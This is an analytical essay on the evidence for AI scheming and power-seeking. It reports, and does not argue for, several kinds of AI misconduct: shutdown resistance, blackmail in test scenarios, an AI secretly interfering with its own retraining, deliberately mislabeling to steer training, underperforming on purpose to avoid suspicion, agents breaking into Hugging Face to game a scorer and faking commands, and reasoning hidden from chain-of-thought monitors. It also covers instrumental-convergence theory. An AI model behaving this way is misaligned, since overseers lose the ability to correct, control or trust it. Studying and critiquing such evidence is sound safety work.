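*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace was enthusiastic at first and raised hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

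Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think that scheming research has repeated several of the mistakes behind this episode. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. They do not claim that AI scheming is impossible or unlikely.

The complaint about anecdotes is only partly fair to the two experiments. Both tested more than a dozen models and reported how often each misbehaved, which is much better evidence than a single anecdote. But running one scenario a thousand times mostly shows how models behave in that scenario. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. To know whether she is a cheat, we would want to watch her play other points, not just replay this one.

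Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls applied strongly to the first reports of shutdown resistance. They point out that perfect behaviour is a poor standard of comparison, because a model that makes random mistakes will also fall short of it. Google DeepMind ran the crucial control, in which the shutdown came after the task was over. The blackmail study seems to have had better controls. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that the blackmail study appeared to find resistance to shutdown even in models with no specific goal. If so, pursuit of an assigned goal cannot explain all of the blackmail.

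To illustrate the lack of theory, Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. The model might waver between the two, which nobody would call a threat to humanity. They argue that a model told both to answer every question and to shut down is in the same position. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results largely support this argument. The comparison works less well for the blackmail study, because nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. Even if a model was only trying to follow its instructions, it chose a method that its safety training should have ruled out.

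The last complaint is about words such as "willing" and "pretending". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage, a role that tells us little about how the actor treats people at home. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a lasting motive from the blackmail study. The comparison offers less reassurance about harm, because a model with access to a real email account could send a real threat while playing a part.

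But talk of motives isn't always a mistake. On Dennett's account, we can attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. Attributing goals to Gemini led to predictions that could have failed. If it wanted to survive, we would expect it to resist shutdown even after finishing its maths, but it didn't. Both its earlier resistance and its later compliance are what we would expect if it wanted to finish the task.

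### What a contrived scenario can reveal

A contrived test can reveal a real disposition. Engineers learn about cars by driving them into concrete blocks at exact speeds, though this hardly ever happens on a road. Likewise, the blackmail study showed that a goal, a threat of shutdown and a compromising secret could be enough to make models from several companies blackmail someone, whereas a model with firm scruples would have accepted the shutdown.

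It is hard to tell which disposition a test has revealed. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model might resist shutdown because it cares about its survival, or because researchers can lead it into almost any behaviour if they adjust the scenario for long enough. It therefore matters how hard the researchers had to search for the behaviour. Palisade's researchers say they found shutdown resistance in about the second set-up they tried, whereas Anthropic adjusted its blackmail scenario to bring the behaviour out.

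Searching of this kind can also make a later control misleading. Researchers who adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect. Similarly, if you roll a hundred pairs of dice and reroll the pairs that show a double six, most of the sixes will disappear, whether or not you paint the dice blue first. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario.

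The researchers built 11 scenarios, some adapted from the blackmail study, and varied 12 features independently. Six features, which they called strategic, affected whether misbehaviour would serve a goal. These included a conflict between the AI's aims and those of the people around it, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. The researchers collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models and recorded unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

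UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* uses a statistical model that assumes each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Giving the AI a goal multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, and so did creating a conflict between its goal and people's. If an AI misbehaved in 10% of runs, either change alone would raise the rate to about 14%, and both together would raise it to 20%.

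These two features had the largest effects of the six strategic ones, larger than that of the threat to the AI. This counts against treating self-preservation as the main driver. Explicit instructions also had large effects. The strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour, though that split depends on which features the researchers chose. The researchers found no trend towards more strategic behaviour in more capable models, but there was some evidence that these models responded more strongly to goal conflict.

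The models acted partly as if they were pursuing goals against people's wishes, so randomness and confusion don't fully explain their misbehavior. But the researchers could not determine why goal conflict had this effect. It might have given a model a reason to delete a message, or only drawn its attention to the possibility.

### Newer models

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the original test.

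One reason to be careful with this zero is that the models may recognise the test. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Haiku 4.5 when it released the model, because its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although interfering with a model's internal activity could have other effects too.

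The other reason is that a model can learn to pass one test without becoming much better behaved elsewhere. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. When Anthropic trained an older model on examples of an AI resisting temptation, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well with far less text, and the model probably learned something more general from it because it was so unlike the tests.

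Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct in the models of 2026. In one scenario, a fictional research team planned a change to an AI that might remove its ability to withdraw consent to further training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Eleven other models together interfered secretly in 1 of 220 runs, though many interfered openly. Because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, these figures don't show how models usually behave or which company's model is safest.

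In another of their experiments, a model had to label whether a different AI had complied with its operator's instructions. The AI had in fact refused, and the researchers told the model that a "non-compliant" label would lead to training that removed the refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always gave the right one. The experiment has an unusually good control, in which a "compliant" label would remove the refusal instead. None of the three models gave a wrong label in 30 runs of the control.

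The errors disappeared when the consequences were reversed, which should not have happened if the Claude models had misunderstood the labels. They seem to have chosen whichever label would preserve the refusal. The sample is small, but this is better evidence of a motive than the original blackmail study provides.

Some models also act to protect other models from shutdown, according to University of California research described by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Under either explanation, the models would not be acting simply out of self-interest.

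### Survival and domination

The shutdown experiments make it very unlikely that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini have a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions in that setting. They are evidence of a motive to finish the task, often combined with a belief that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The blackmail study is harder to interpret, because a wish to survive, an assigned goal and the scenario's resemblance to a familiar story could all have contributed.

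Even proof that a model wants to survive would not show that it wants to dominate, since it might be content with a guarantee that nobody would switch it off. In the blackmail scenario, the model needed only to change one executive's decision, and in the shutdown experiment it needed only to reach the next maths problem. Neither experiment tested whether a model would take more power than it needed if offered the chance.

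The labelling experiment comes closer, because the Claude models tried to influence how developers would train other AI systems. This goal reaches beyond the current task, and a model that pursued it widely could weaken people's control over AI. But the models were protecting a refusal they seemed to approve of, and we do not know whether they would have sought wider influence over training.

To test whether a model wishes to dominate, researchers would have to remove its other reasons for seeking power. Suppose a model that schedules shifts at a hospital has finished the week's schedule, and nobody is threatening to replace it. It then discovers that it could give itself authority over the hospital's payroll and hiring. The researchers could vary whether this authority would help with next week's schedule and whether the model had reason to think anyone would notice. If the model repeatedly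 took the authority when it had no use for it, that would be evidence of a motive that neither of the 2025 experiments tested for. A refusal would be weaker evidence that the motive was absent, since a model that wanted to dominate might refuse while it waited for a better opportunity.

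## What systems say about themselves, and what people say about them

Some AI systems have written that they want freedom or power, or that humanity is obsolete, and people often quote these statements as evidence that AI wants to dominate.

### Sydney's wish to be free

In February 2023, Microsoft gave testers access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, ran on an OpenAI model. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

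Roose had brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that a person hides, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. When he asked what destructive things its shadow self might do, it mentioned hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Those answers fit his questions. But the chatbot also told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, which he had not asked for, so his questions don't fully explain its behavior. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

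*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a more general explanation. A language model learns to continue text. To make a chatbot, developers give it text that reads like a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next lines. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about a captive AI, a plea for freedom may be the most fitting next line, because the training text contains many such stories. A model's threat may not reflect any goal of its own, just as a novelist can write a villain's threat without threatening the reader.

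They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model need not have picked an object. If you ask it to reveal the object and then rerun that step, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, a model does not settle on one character at the start of a conversation, and each message narrows the range of characters it might be playing. If someone had rerun Roose's conversation from an early message, the wish for power might never have come up. The wish would be harder to dismiss if it came up however the conversation began.

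### The manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days, the agents were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete in manifestos.

People had many ways to influence these posts. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that each agent has a personality file, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of MIRI found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, several posts about agents wanting to talk in private appear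 to have advertised commercial services.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually four hours or more, but the agent's owner can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting by itself, and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

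Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories. The timing data do not quite establish this, because an owner who tells an agent when to post may still let it decide what to write. Li also found that promotional language and similar signs of human influence were no more common among agents with irregular timing. Platformer reports that when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, connected his agent to Moltbook, it wrote posts much like those of other agents. Models may therefore write such posts with little encouragement, especially on a forum already full of them.

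The manifestos are poor evidence of a goal, whether people wrote them or AI systems did while role-playing. A system seriously planning a takeover would also have little reason to announce it on a public forum.

### Characters with tools

An AI that is playing a character may still do what the character says if it can use tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* points out that if a chatbot plays a helpful assistant and gives you a pasta recipe, you still have the recipe. Likewise, if an agent pretends to write a program and the program works, it has written a program. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about harm. Someone tricked by an agent into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort in knowing that the agent was playing a part.

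Sydney could do little except write. The OpenClaw agents described in *When Agents Talk* (2026) have lasting access to their owners' files, can install new skills from outside sources and can run commands on the computer. The main risk the paper identifies is that malicious people could plant instructions in the forum that large numbers of agents would read and follow. This could cause serious damage even if no agent had a hostile goal.

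A takeover would require an agent to stay in a role for much longer than a single theft would. Li found that as agents replied to one another, the distinctive content of a thread lost half its strength in less than one further level of replies. That makes a spontaneous campaign by agents on Moltbook unlikely. But a personality file that an agent reads every time it wakes could keep a role going for as long as the file exists.

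### Reading a model's reasoning

A chain of thought is usually better evidence of motive than a public declaration, because the model uses it to work out what to do. One model explained in its reasoning that it was making a stolen answer slightly worse to avoid suspicion, which no one could have told from the answer alone. The most capable models that METR studied also relied on writing out their reasoning for hard tasks, so they could not easily avoid it.

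A chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer. It is *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

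*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%. It also cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two studies covered different models, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Another 2026 result suggests one reason: training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points without making the answers less accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the unfaithful chains of thought in Chen and colleagues' experiment tended to be longer, so a long explanation isn't a sign of candour.

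These tests do not show that a model could conceal a plan to break into a company. A model can use a hint without working anything out, whereas a break-in takes many steps, which the model has to keep track of somewhere. But a motive might work more like a hint. A slight preference for keeping access to a server could sway hundreds of small decisions without the model mentioning it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions more accurately. The paper argues that such explanations do help, which makes them some evidence of how a model will behave, even if they omit part of the cause.

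The bigger problem is that models may need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them reason in writing first. They estimated that, under this restriction, GPT-5.5 gets tasks right half the time when those tasks would take a person just over three minutes. That task length had doubled roughly every year for six years, and their median forecast was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. A person can think of a lie in three minutes, but planning a takeover would take far longer.

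Newer models may already have moved beyond this trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. OpenAI also said that the set of tasks Astra can do without any chain of thought had greatly expanded. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning was still readable and informative. Investigators of an incident like the Hugging Face attack might therefore learn less from Astra's reasoning than Wijk and colleagues learned from the agents they studied.

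Developers could also make the problem worse by punishing models for what they write. Davies and Bearman warn that a model trained this way may learn to hide a bad intention while still acting on it.

### A reassuring answer from GPT-4o

We should be just as careful with statements that make AI sound safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered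 no, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

Thorstad thinks this illustrates language models' moral understanding. He argues that models with it are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal, and that we cannot assume a future superintelligence would need instructions as crude as Russell's.

The answer shows that GPT-4o could tell what was wrong with the plan. Russell's imaginary system either cannot tell this or does not take it into account. But a system can recognise that something is wrong and do it anyway. For example, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the company was off limits.

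GPT-4o was also role-playing, because Thorstad had asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer. If Sydney's wish for power is weak evidence of a goal because Sydney was playing a role, so is GPT-4o's concern for humanity. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. Such a system would have refused too, so GPT-4o's refusal does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

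When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, the refusal is itself the conduct we care about, because it withholds the instructions. A system running a cancer laboratory is different, because the harm would come from what it did over weeks of work. Thorstad's question also named a monstrous act and asked for a verdict on it. An agent in a laboratory would more often have the chance to do something less serious, such as skipping a safety check to save a week, and nobody would ask it beforehand whether that was wrong. Researchers could simulate this situation with a tight deadline and count how often the agent skipped the check.

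What a model says is still connected to what it does. When Anthropic trained a model on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, the model also misbehaved less in simulated work. So GPT-4o's answer is mildly encouraging about its conduct, but testing that conduct would provide much better evidence.

### How retellings add a motive

Most people rely on summaries to learn what AI systems have done, and a summary can attribute to a system a motive that the original researchers did not find. The table compares findings by METR and by Wijk and colleagues with retellings by 80,000 Hours, the writer Jonathan Cook and the technology site Gizmodo.

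| Finding | Retelling | What the retelling adds |
|---|---|---|
| METR: agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment | 80,000 Hours: models can do this "in pursuit of their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute" | Goals independent of the task |
| Wijk and colleagues: agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked | Cook: the agents "developed their own goals" | A suggestion that the goals had nothing to do with the test |
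| Wijk and colleagues: agents with impossible tasks looked together for ways to fool the scorer | Gizmodo: the bots "spontaneously decided to stop acting as individual agents" | A decision to merge into a group |

The phrase about independent goals comes from the introduction to the 80,000 Hours video. In the video, the presenter corrects the impression it gives by describing a narrower motive of finishing a task and winning approval. On this account, computing power is a means to a goal that came from training and from the user's request.

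"Their own goals" is misleading because it has several meanings. It can mean goals that nobody assigned, and Cook is right in that sense, since nobody told the agents to study the scorer or attack Hugging Face. It can also mean goals that the developer would object to, and OpenAI did object. But many readers will take it to mean that the agents wanted something unrelated to the test for its own sake, and the investigators found no evidence of that.

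Cook also writes that the agents "hid their tracks". About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands that agents had successfully faked, but these were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. But Cook understates what happened when he says the agents "tried to invade" a real part of the web, because they got in.

Nobody ordered the agents to cooperate, as Gizmodo says, but the cooperation grew out of one agent's request for help, and many agents still cared about their own scores. Recruiters had to press reluctant agents into risky experiments, which would not have been necessary if the group were a "hive mind", as Gizmodo calls it.

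A retelling can also make an incident sound too ordinary. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport (2026) described an agent swarm as little more than a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into steps and passes them to others. He later wrote in an added note that this is how standard swarms work, but that his description gave the impression that OpenAI had launched a few of these programs. In fact, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, and some of them found one another.

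### "Went rogue" and "wants"

"Rogue" causes similar confusion. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* criticises hundreds of "breathless headlines" that used the word for the Hugging Face attack. In Scientific American, Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue and said it had cheated as a way out. Marius Hobbhahn thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals. Neither man claims the agent had malicious goals, but many readers will infer them from a headline that uses "rogue".

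METR's term "rogue deployment" has the same problem. METR defines it as agents running without human knowledge or permission, so agents that kept running because they misunderstood an instruction would count. People who hear the term may picture a rebellion, which the definition does not require.

The word "wants" is harder to avoid. Live Science quotes Oli Buckley's view that the failure wasn't "that the AI wanted to hack something", then says in its own words that the models "simply wanted to find out more information". On Dennett's account, this use of "wanted" is fine if it helps to predict behaviour. Saying that the agents wanted to understand the scorer helps to explain why they attacked a site that might hold records of other test runs, and why some lost interest when they found nothing useful. A desire merely to hack would not explain their choice of target.

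Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, went further and told Live Science that only humans have intent and models have none. Nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, so on his view nobody intended the break-in. Yet hundreds of agents singled out the company and worked for days to get inside. Ward and colleagues' test lets us call the break-in intentional without assuming that the agents felt anything or wanted to rule.

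### Who gains from a dramatic account

AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful. Live Science notes that OpenAI's account of the attack both warned of a danger and showed off what its newest models could do. Buckley told the site that when we read such announcements, we should keep in mind that the industry is competing to build ever more powerful models. He said this "doesn't make the findings untrue", but that we should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

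Cook rejects the idea that the alarm is only hype. He argues that the companies tried to keep their troubles quiet, that the revelations have made regulation more likely, and that news of runaway agents seems to frighten investors more than it impresses them. He also thinks the companies have selfish reasons for speaking up now, namely to head off regulation and keep worried researchers from leaving.

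A company gains if customers believe its model is brilliant, but loses if they believe the company cannot control it. The most convenient story for the company is therefore that an extremely capable model meant no harm and was just too keen to finish its task. The evidence from July suggests roughly this, but OpenAI would also like people to believe it, so it deserves particularly careful checking. Wijk and colleagues disclose that, in response to OpenAI's feedback, they made corrections and also edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report.

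When a speaker has a stake in a claim, we should ask how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would announce an alarming capability 90% of the time if it were real, and 45% of the time if it were not. The announcement would still double the odds that the capability is real. It would provide no evidence only if the company were equally likely to make it either way.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more convincing. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman say the disclosure brought the company a lot of unwelcome scrutiny. Stewart's work on Moltbook is credible for the same reason. He works for an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, and he showed that some of the most alarming screenshots were misleading.

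The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on the speaker. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to open may want to sell you a lock, but you can ask him to open the door. Outsiders can check claims about hacking in a similar way. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, with more than 17,000 recorded actions, before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and AISI runs its own tests of what models can do. Claims about motive are harder to check because OpenAI holds the transcripts and has deactivated the model that carried out most of the attack.

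## The claim that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Some researchers think we can predict that an AI will want power even if we have no evidence of what it wants, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. If they are right, an AI that was able to take over would usually have a reason to do so.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous. It can't win games while it is off, so it would resist being switched off. More computing power would help it play better, so it would try to break into other machines. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro also lists a system's drive to preserve its own goals. If someone reprogrammed the robot to lose at chess, it would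 win fewer games, so a robot whose goal is to win has a reason to prevent this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012, as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, have treated power as a convergent goal too.

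Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a system could be far cleverer than any human and still want only to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone would not lead such a system to replace a pointless goal with a better one.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, so we need a separate argument about which are likely. A company that trains a system to do accounts seems more likely to get one whose goal is to do accounts than one whose goal is to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers this a fair objection to Bostrom's argument but sets it aside to examine the rest.

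### Why the argument needs no malice

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that had to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such a system would bear nobody ill will. It looks for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and any plan that leaves people some resources is slightly less likely to work. Even if the system knows that people would hate the plan, this will not change its choice unless its objective gives weight to what they want.

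Clark reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people can interrupt an AI. Suppose a system cataloguing a library expects to finish 1,000 pages if nobody stops it, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will stop it after 500. It will then finish 950 pages on average, so it would gain an average of 50 pages by removing the risk of interruption. The same calculation would apply if it were vaccinating children.

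This gives the system a reason to reduce the risk, which it could do in many ways. It could obey its operators so well that they never want to stop it, or make itself indispensable. It could also manipulate them or get rid of them. Clark says the argument does not determine which option the system would choose, because that depends on the drawbacks of each.

He also limits the argument to systems that are sure of their goal and their competence. If the cataloguing system thought it might have misunderstood its instructions, it would have a reason to leave its operators able to stop it, because they might be correcting a mistake.

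### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. The agent's *reward function* assigns a reward to each state, and the agent always takes the actions that earn it the most reward.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in state A and stays there. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose between states B, C and D, and it stays in the one it picks. It cares only about the reward in its final state. We don't know the rewards, but we assume they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so the probability of a tie is zero.

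Each of the four final states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent goes left only if A has the highest, so it goes right for three quarters of the reward functions. If A represents shutdown and there are 999 other final states instead of three, the agent avoids shutdown for 99.9% of the reward functions. It does so because one of the other states probably has the highest reward. We have not assumed that it wants to survive or likes power.

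Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could obtain from it, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so going right also gives the agent more power.

Their theorem covers every way of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, and it does not require the rewards to be independent. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour the right-hand path, they mean that at least as many of these shuffles favour right as left. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the 4 is on the right in 18 of the 24 shuffles and on the left in the other six.

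The majority is not always so large. If three states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, the agent strictly prefers to go right only when A has the 0, because otherwise it can get a 1 either way. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, so the proportion of shuffles that favor a behavior is not the probability that a real system will behave that way.

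The result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare A with the junction, and with random rewards it would be equally likely to choose either. The theorem also assumes that the agent decides perfectly and has full knowledge of the current state. Turner and colleagues accept that trained systems rarely act optimally and that most real tasks hide some information, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. In his dissertation, Turner extends the results to many kinds of non-optimal decision-making.

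Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left would get the player killed by a ghost. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. But the game contains nobody for the player to rule. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. In his dissertation, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which the theorem does not establish.

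### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad thinks the thesis of instrumental convergence seems more powerful than it is because people use it for three different claims:

1. *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.
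3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's statement includes the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals and that he is happy to earn it through a salary. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people would do great harm to others for money or power, and most would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could manage it. An argument that AI will take over therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

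Gallow also separates the first two claims, but he emphasises what an agent would have to give up to gain power. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He also imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

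Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent system than for us. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a billion-dollar cheque lying across the street. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so we cannot assume that the drawbacks would be small without assuming something about the system's desires. He is right about some drawbacks, since greater skill would not make robbery more acceptable to someone who objects to stealing. But skill does reduce the chance of failure, which makes a plan more attractive to any agent that wants it to succeed.

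### Is misalignment enough?

The bank example depends on Thorstad having scruples, which an AI might lack. Carlsmith and others argue that developers will probably deploy misaligned systems and that some of these will seek power on a disastrous scale. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government.

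Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough for a system to judge disempowering humanity worthwhile. Suppose the system ought to count humanity's disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 units. In what he calls *catastrophic underweighting*, it counts the loss as only 5, so a gain of 6 would outweigh it. In *rapid swamping*, it counts the loss correctly but values each factory it builds at 1 unit and expects to build a million of them.

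People who expect such failures often point to cases like the boat-racing system and the shield collector. Another system earned rewards when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. When a system that had learned to open chests with keys moved to a place with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple. A language model can explain why hoarding keys makes no sense, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. He also relies on GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours, which is weak evidence of what a model would do. He says no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

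More recent evidence counts against part of this reply. The models METR studied and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable than the tomato-watering system, yet some of them cheated by breaking rules they clearly understood.

But Thorstad is right about the degree of misalignment. None of these systems had to choose between its task and humanity's control over its own future, so we do not know how much weight they would give that control. Their cheating shows that they valued a good score more than certain rules, but not that they would value it more than everything else.

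### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem. He first argues that it supports the wrong premise. In his view, resistance to shutdown matters mainly once a system is already trying to disempower humanity, because it explains why people could not switch the system off. The theorem does not show that a system would try to disempower humanity.

In the theorem, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it gets into a better position to save them. The theorem covers agents with many kinds of goals, so it could apply to a system that resists shutdown only because it wants to finish a library catalogue. Such a system could still avoid shutdown by cataloguing the books well, without ruling anyone.

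His second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose developers offer an AI Dreamland instead of shutting it down. Dreamland is a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and the AI can move between them but never leave the set. We can add Dreamland to the earlier example by replacing state A with nine of these states and keeping B, C and D. If all 12 rewards are random and independent, the agent chooses Dreamland 75% of the time. By making Dreamland bigger, we could bring that percentage as close to 100% as we liked.

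If real systems would behave like this, developers could protect us from them by teaching them about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might reply that a sensible agent would consider all the dreams much the same and value them as a single state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But if it is right, we cannot predict what an agent will do just by counting states, and the conclusion that it would avoid shutdown was based on that count.

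A defender could add that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to most goals. An agent that wants paperclips cares whether the world outside contains factories or forests, but has no reason to care how many sheep it counts. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent's goals concern the outside world. So the case for avoiding shutdown depends on what AI systems want as well as on the number of states.

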